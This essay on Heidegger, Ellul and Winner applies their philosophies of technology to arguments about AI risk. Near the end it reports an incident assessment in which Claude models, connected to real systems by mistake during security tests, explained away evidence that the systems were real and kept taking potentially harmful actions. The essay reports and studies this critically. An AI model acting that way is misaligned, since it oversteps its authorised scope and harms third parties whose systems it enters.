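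In Ellul's account, people can lose something to technique even when it serves them well. As Winner reads him, the secret of technique is that it serves virtually all human needs and serves them well, "One at a time." The village gets electricity and a new clinic, each by the best available method, without anyone deciding whether life in the valley should change as a whole. Losing that choice is easier to recognise than the loss Heidegger describes, because people can want it back without first accepting a theory of being.

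One of the two losses can also occur without the other. If the villagers vote the dam down to protect the price of their houses, they keep some say over a technical project, which matters for Ellul. Heidegger would see little change, since the valley is still an asset to everyone who voted.

### What people can do

Heidegger recommends releasement, which for the villagers would mean using the electricity without accepting that the river is only a source of it. Lin quotes a description of releasement as neither passive nor entirely active, a self-restraint that allows things to present themselves "on their own terms". The thinking that goes with it is preparatory and guarantees no particular future. If the problem is the will to master everything, trying to master technology may just extend that will, so waiting makes some sense.

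Ellul also distrusted campaigns, though for sociological reasons. According to Rognon (2023), he held that the technical system had completely absorbed the American counterculture of the 1970s, and that it needed such protest, as a kind of breathing, to reproduce itself. Rognon adds that many transhumanists, who hope to improve human beings through technology, later came out of that counterculture. Ellul therefore put his hope in individuals. His preference for anarchy fits this distrust of large organisations. Gervais (2012), in *Temporalité et transcendance dans la pensée de Jacques Ellul*, approaches that preference through Ellul's praise of the present.

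But if technique has shaped everybody, it is hard to see how an individual could be independent enough to resist it. Ellul's answer is his Christian faith. Lin explains that Ellul thought people treat technology as a religion, because they trust it and look to it for meaning. So the first act of resistance is to stop treating it as sacred. Ellul believed that true freedom comes from God, who is outside the technical system. A person receives this freedom in prayer, which involves both God's free gift and the person's decision to take part. Ellul offered no Christian programme for technology and didn't expect anyone to live without technique. A villager who shared his faith would still use electric light but could refuse to accept the ministry's calculation as final.

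This gives believers a place to stand outside technology, which Ellul's sociology seems to rule out, but readers without the faith have only the sociology. Mitcham, who has followed Ellul's work since 1964, worries that Ellul's ultimate allegiance to theology may distort his social thought. The worry is reasonable, because an author who believes that only God can free people has less reason to look for ways out within society and may miss some. The theologian George Pattison objected that Ellul rests his hope on "an impossible eschatological future", meaning the end of history. Lin replies that Pattison overlooks the turn to God in the present. Turning to God gives believers something to do now, but it doesn't tell the village how to save the valley.

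Winner accuses both Heidegger and Ellul of "thoughtful passivity". He quotes the end of *The Technological Society*, where man finds that there is "no exit" from his artificial creation. He also cites Heidegger's remark in *What Is Called Thinking?* that people must first respond to the nature of technology and only then ask how to master it, a question that "may turn out to be nonsensical". Winner grants that Ellul is partly trying to provoke readers into action, but he finds no hint of hope in Ellul's closing pages. Winner says he will not discuss Heidegger's theory thoroughly, so his case against Heidegger relies on very little text.

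Ellul can reply that he put the hope in his theological books and that a sociologist's job is to describe the trap accurately. Heidegger can use Winner's own views in his defence. Winner mocks philosophers who prescribe a "new ethic" for technology, and he concedes that a philosopher can succeed completely in criticising Western metaphysics and still not know how to act. He can hardly blame Heidegger, then, for not telling us how to act.

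Still, the charge is fair to Heidegger in one respect. If the ministry holds a public hearing next month, releasement allows the villagers to attend but gives them no reason to. Ellul gives them one, since he values refusal even when it is likely to fail. Flipo observes that few critics of technology follow Heidegger into a merely poetic thinking without political prospects, and the hearing illustrates why.

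### One essence and many designs

The American philosopher Andrew Feenberg objects that both men give technology one fixed essence. As Turanlı (2017) explains in *Martin Heidegger on Technology: A Response to Essentialist Charge*, Feenberg argues against Heidegger that if technology has an essence of rational control and follows its own path, human agency disappears from its history. Feenberg holds instead that politics and culture enter into technology itself. When a dam is planned, anglers may demand a fish ladder, farmers downstream may demand a minimum flow, and the villagers may get a lower dam that spares their houses. The winners' values are built into the dam, so two dams on the same river may affect their valleys very differently.

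Turanlı defends Heidegger by examining what he means by "essence". Heidegger compares it to the essence of a house or a state, meaning the ways in which these "hold sway, administer themselves, develop and decay". The philosopher Iain Thomson, whom Turanlı cites, adds that such an essence belongs to one historical period rather than being a timeless property that all devices share. This answers the charge of ahistoricism. Turanlı also argues that the essence of technology depends on human will, because Heidegger says that only what is "granted" endures, and only humans can grant. This seems backwards, since Heidegger denies that people control how things are revealed to them.

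David Tabachnick, another defender whom Turanlı discusses, points to a highway bridge that Heidegger counts as an authentic thing. One such case shows that a modern structure need not reduce everything around it to stock. But it also helps Feenberg, because if only some modern bridges do this, the difference may well be in their design, and Heidegger says almost nothing about design. Heidegger's better reply is that most disputes over design stay within Gestell. The farmers state their demand in cubic metres per second, and the fish ladder may be there to protect a catch. This is true of many disputes, though probably not of one where villagers want the dam moved because their dead are buried in the valley.

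Ellul is more vulnerable than Heidegger to Feenberg's objection. He claims that efficiency determines which design survives, but people must first decide what a dam should be efficient at. Mitcham finds engineering "conspicuous by its absence" from all of Ellul's books, although he regards it as the source of modern technology's dynamism. Ellul wrote much more about what technicians do to society than about how they choose among designs that would all work.

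Roden accepts more of Ellul than Feenberg does. In *In and Out of Control*, he separates Ellul's account of technique's essence, which is efficiency, from his account of the conditions under which technique becomes autonomous, and argues that the two are incompatible. Drawing on Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability, the capacity of a sign to be repeated in new contexts, Roden argues that techniques can multiply only if people can copy them from one setting into another. A turbine design may pass from a private company to a socialist ministry and then to a village cooperative, each with its own purposes. Roden concludes that technique may be self-augmenting and uncontrollable, much as Ellul describes, without imposing any particular values.

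Heidegger could say that this does not apply to him, since Gestell is a way for things to appear and not a list of values. Ellul would naturally reply that efficiency is itself a value and comes with every copy of the turbine. But the cooperative might look for the most efficient way to generate power without flooding the valley, in which case technique would serve the villagers' own values. Ellul could answer that the villagers still had to turn their attachment to the valley into a design specification before anyone would take it into account. That would be a real loss, and it is compatible with Roden's argument, but it is far from enough to show, as Ellul needs to, that technique imposes the same values everywhere.

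## Winner's Autonomous Technology and the arguments about AI risk

Winner's theory centres on how people adjust what they ask for to suit those who build technology, as villagers do when they turn their attachment to a valley into a design specification for dam builders. He says his notion of autonomous technology stems "most directly" from Ellul's autonomous technique, but he forgoes a thorough treatment of Heidegger.

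The word "autonomous" comes from moral philosophy. For Kant, a will is autonomous when it follows laws it gives itself, and heteronomous when its laws come from something outside it. People expect human will to govern technology. If technology is autonomous, human will no longer does so, and Ellul concluded that people then have no autonomy left. Winner, more cautiously, treats the widespread feeling that technology is out of control as a symptom and tries to find its cause.

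### Reverse adaptation

Winner uses the term "reverse adaptation" for "the adjustment of human ends to match the character of the available means". He thinks this happens often, although people usually assume that someone starts with an end in mind, chooses a tool, uses it, and judges the result by the original end.

One of Winner's examples is the computer-scored test, which can measure only what a student can show by marking squares with a pencil in about four hours. American high-school seniors nevertheless spent much of their time practising for the College Board's entrance examinations, and by the 1970s people were concerned that pupils were writing worse because multiple-choice questions didn't measure writing. An official of the testing organisation said teachers had warned that if the test did not require writing, "writing won't be valued in the schools".

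Schools needed a way to compare pupils, and the comparison then changed what counted as an education, though nobody had decided that writing was unimportant. In 2005 the College Board added a compulsory essay to its main admissions exam, which it later dropped. People can therefore partly undo reverse adaptation, although an essay question also gives teachers a reason to teach whatever the graders reward.

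Winner thinks habit and circumstance both contribute. The psychologist Kenneth Keniston argued that technological society trains people so heavily in problem-solving and measurement that play, fantasy and feeling take second place. Institutions also tend to assume that everyone already knows the ends, so only arguments about methods affect decisions.

Large organisations have a further reason to reshape ends. An electricity company has to plan its power stations years ahead, which is harder when customers or voters may change their minds. The company can reduce this uncertainty by influencing what they want. In Winner's view, the company still has directors and human wishes still matter. He compares the situation to a car with a driver who is still at the wheel but no longer steers in the way that people imagine.

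Reverse adaptation is hard to distinguish from an ordinary change of mind. People often revise their aims for good reasons when they learn what is possible. Someone who buys a telephone and then wants to talk to distant friends every week has not obviously lost anything. Winner needs a way to find out which new wants people would keep if they thought about them, and the method he proposes at the end of his book is partly meant to provide one.

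### Who is responsible?

Winner also argues, with examples mainly from war, that complex systems make it hard to hold anyone responsible. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the trains to the death camps, told his judges in Jerusalem that he had been a small cog. After American soldiers massacred civilians at My Lai, Lieutenant William Calley's defence was that he was a mere cipher in a vast army, while his superiors said that they could not control everything in the field. On these accounts, everyone involved was either too close to the deed or too far from it to be at fault, so that, as Winner puts it, "everyone is safe except the victims". He doesn't accept these excuses, but he thinks that large organisations produce them in large numbers.

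Winner saw the same problem in computing. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, had written that a programmer may set up an evolving program without understanding its limits, and so does not have full responsibility or credit for what it does. Winner asked in 1977, "What is to stop an incomprehensible program from developing a lethal edge?" and did not expect the programmer to prevent it. His question is still a good one, but programmers have more responsibility than Minsky suggested, because they can answer for the decision to run a program even when they cannot predict what it will do.

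Seymour Melman, who wrote about the American military economy, objected to talk of autonomous technology. "Men may be captives, but only of other men," he wrote, and he thought that describing people as captives of their weapons made it harder to do anything about the weapons. He wanted to identify the top decision-makers and find out how they kept control. Winner replies that such criticisms "make a great deal of sense". He admits that his approach is one-sided and that similar ideas have sometimes accompanied fascist philosophies, but defends it by arguing that the more obvious ways of talking about politics leave out important questions.

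That reply is rather thin, but Winner has a better one later in the book. In the late 1960s, a presidential panel studied the Department of Defense, Melman's own subject, and often could not find out where important decisions were made or who deserved the blame for them. If a presidential panel cannot find the decision-makers, Melman's advice to look for them is incomplete. But Winner also describes "plausible deniability", in which officials arrange in advance not to hear things they would rather not know. Melman could fairly reply that in such cases people create the confusion to protect themselves.

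### Frankenstein and the case for unplugging things

Winner reads Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as a parable about responsibility. In the films, an assistant steals a criminal's brain and the creature goes on a rampage, so the trouble comes from a faulty part. In the novel, Victor Frankenstein runs away on the night his creature first opens its eyes. The creature, harmless at that point, learns to speak and read by itself, and when it meets its maker again it asks for a place among human beings. Victor agrees to make it a companion, then tears the unfinished companion apart because he fears the two might have children. Winner thinks the novel is really about the plight of things that people create but "not in a context of sufficient care".

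The Frankenstein parable fits technologies with one identifiable maker best. Victor works alone, so the reader knows who neglected the creature, whereas Winner's chapter on responsibility is about organisations in which nobody can say who did what. But Winner is right that a maker's duties don't end once the invention works. He thinks people treat technology as a licence to forget, because they want electricity without having to think about the power station. He calls the result sleepwalking rather than determinism, which leaves open the possibility that people will start paying attention.

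Winner's proposal for waking up is "epistemological Luddism". The original Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines in the early nineteenth century. Winner suggests giving up technologies temporarily, without destroying them. A group might agree to do without the car, television or telephone for a while, record the discomforts and new habits that follow, and then decide whether to take the device back, and on what terms. An institution could disconnect part of its system in the same way. He considers it even more important to "let dying artifice die" by no longer repairing some systems as they fail.

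Disconnecting a device would test reverse adaptation, because people would find out what they still wanted without it. But Winner rules out any act that endangers life or safety, and he thinks disconnecting an institution's systems would probably cause "some variety of chaos and confusion". The method is therefore easiest to use on devices people can do without, but his theory is mainly about systems they depend on. An office that has just started using an AI system could switch it off for a month, but after ten years it might no longer employ anyone who remembered how to do the work without it.

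### Can anybody stop AI?

Neither Heidegger, Ellul nor Winner was writing about present-day AI, so applying their theories to it is a matter of interpretation. Three claims about AI risk are easy to run together:

- Nobody can stop the development of AI. This is Ellul's claim about technique, applied to a single technology.
- Institutions and human ends gradually bend to fit AI systems. This is close to Winner's reverse adaptation.
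- A particular AI system acts against its makers' intentions. This is misalignment.

*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) defends a version of the claim that nobody can stop it. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. They write that "the future course of civilization has already been fixed", at least to a first approximation. Like Ellul, they argue that each invention depends on earlier ones and follows soon after them. Besides Bell and Gray, they cite Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, who independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. They add that the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency and tax officials after more than 10,000 years of separate development.

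They then consider technologies that people have restrained. They argue that governments could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas do the same job almost as cheaply. Nothing else does what nuclear weapons do, so many countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Human cloning is a real exception, but they say it would take decades to bring any competitive advantage. AI could in principle do every task, so a country that refused it would quickly fall behind. They also don't think people can stop at AI that merely assists workers, because a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms at once.

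The argument about substitutes is good, and it improves on Ellul, who had no clear account of why some techniques fail to spread. But their own example, nuclear weapons, supports them less than they suggest. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more could have built them, and South Africa dismantled its own. They also concede that people can delay or regulate a technology, and say only that "these actions will only delay the inevitable". A delay of ten or twenty years could matter a great deal if researchers used it to make AI safer.

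Luke Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, rejects total determinism on similar grounds and argues that people can favour some kinds of technology over others. *Water Above the Ocean*, whose author is more of a determinist than most, accepts that the way a society produces things largely shapes it. But it points out that Barnett and colleagues offer only "a paragraph and a half of possibilities" to support their claim that full automation will be good. Even if nobody can prevent something, that isn't a reason to speed it up.

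A recent case partly supports both sides. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). This is another near-simultaneous discovery, and one company's silence would not have hidden the weaknesses from the other. The companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs".

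Yet OpenAI and Anthropic told the United States government first and consulted it about what to disclose. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that neither company will publish its methods. Ellul's automatism of technical choice doesn't lead one to expect this, since the companies are deliberately keeping a powerful new method from others. But they restrained publication, not the development of the models that made the discovery. They are also hurrying to move their own systems to newer cryptography by the middle of 2027, which illustrates Ellul's point that the problems techniques cause seem to call for further techniques. So the case shows that companies can gain time, but not that they can stop development.

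Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) rejects the picture of AI as something like a separate species. It compares AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies and were still "normal" technologies in its sense. A review in Jotwell explains that the paper separates invention, innovation and diffusion. A company may train a new language model (invention) and somebody may build a legal research tool with it (innovation), but law firms still have to decide to use the tool (diffusion). Winner made much the same objection to Ellul, who merged invention with adoption.

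The gap between invention and adoption protects people less when a single user can do harm. Almost nobody had adopted the unreleased models that found the cryptographic weaknesses, yet both companies still had to change their plans. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects more broadly that superintelligent AI may bring changes so large that treating it as normal would leave people unprepared.

### Institutions that no longer need people

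The claim that institutions bend to AI does not require any AI system to disobey. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these institutions depend on human work and thought. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of the economy and wages have made up close to 60 per cent for over a century, so firms need people as both customers and workers.

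If AI replaces most human labour, firms that insist on close human oversight may lose to competitors that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies can then use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes the change harder to reverse. Kulveit and colleagues think this could happen while people get richer, and that it could eventually leave them unable to meet even basic needs. They say that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

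Winner would recognise most of this, especially the prosperity that hides a loss of control. But he is mainly concerned with people whose ends have changed, such as teachers who stop valuing writing because the test doesn't measure it. The people Kulveit and colleagues describe might want the same things as before but have no power to get them. The large systems Winner describes also need disciplined workers, who can strike or refuse. Unplugging an AI system for a month might teach people what they want from it, but it would not restore the bargaining power of workers who are no longer needed.

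The weakest step is probably the one from economic to political power. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote and governments take good care of them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live among workers, and that nobody knows how a state would behave if almost all its citizens were in the same position. This is true, but it also means there is little direct evidence for their forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If governments could slow AI down, they would have more time to protect people's influence, so the forecast depends partly on whether anybody can stop or delay the technology.

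### When a system acts against its makers' intentions

Misalignment needs a different kind of evidence. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Anthropic found two faults: the models tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and they continued the task even when this could do harm. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

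The investigators learned this by experimenting on the models. They reran Claude Mythos 5 from points partway through its incident, with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the setting was real did not meaningfully change what the model did, and the model stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of one such test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models.

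All these models came from one company working under much the same commercial pressures. Ellul's theory applies equally to all of them, so it cannot explain why one was more reckless than another. Ellul was describing how efficiency comes to dominate a society, and he did not discuss how a trained program selects its next action, so a model that pursues its task whatever the harm should not be mistaken for technique itself. Heidegger's theory is even less relevant, since things could appear to everyone as standing-reserve whether or not any program ever disobeyed. Ellul can help to explain why companies keep building more capable systems before they fully understand them, but people have to test a given system to find out whether it is misaligned.

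Winner's question about incomprehensible programs is more relevant. In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. By September, it had concluded that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs, and it could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning. An outside partner had built the tests, so everyone involved could point to extenuating circumstances. Yet responsibility did not simply disappear, as Winner might have expected it would. Anthropic accepted that its models had fallen short, notified the affected parties and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

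### Does better control make things worse?

A follower of Heidegger could object to the whole effort to make AI safe. Engineers respond to incidents with more tests, more monitoring and tighter restrictions, and for Heidegger this will to mastery belongs to Gestell, the way of seeing the world as a stock of things to order. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as how well a system satisfies what humans want. Success in this sense might be even worse than failure, because a perfectly aligned AI could supply whatever anybody ordered, and people might then find it harder than ever to see the world any other way.

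This is a reason to doubt that alignment is all that matters, but alignment is still needed. The owners of the systems that Claude entered needed protection whatever their view of Being. Heidegger did not suggest that engineers should leave reactors uncontrolled, and the devices people can keep under releasement are presumably safe. Safety also cannot wait for a change in outlook, because on Heidegger's account no human action can directly bring about a new way for the world to appear, while engineers can disconnect a test from the internet today.
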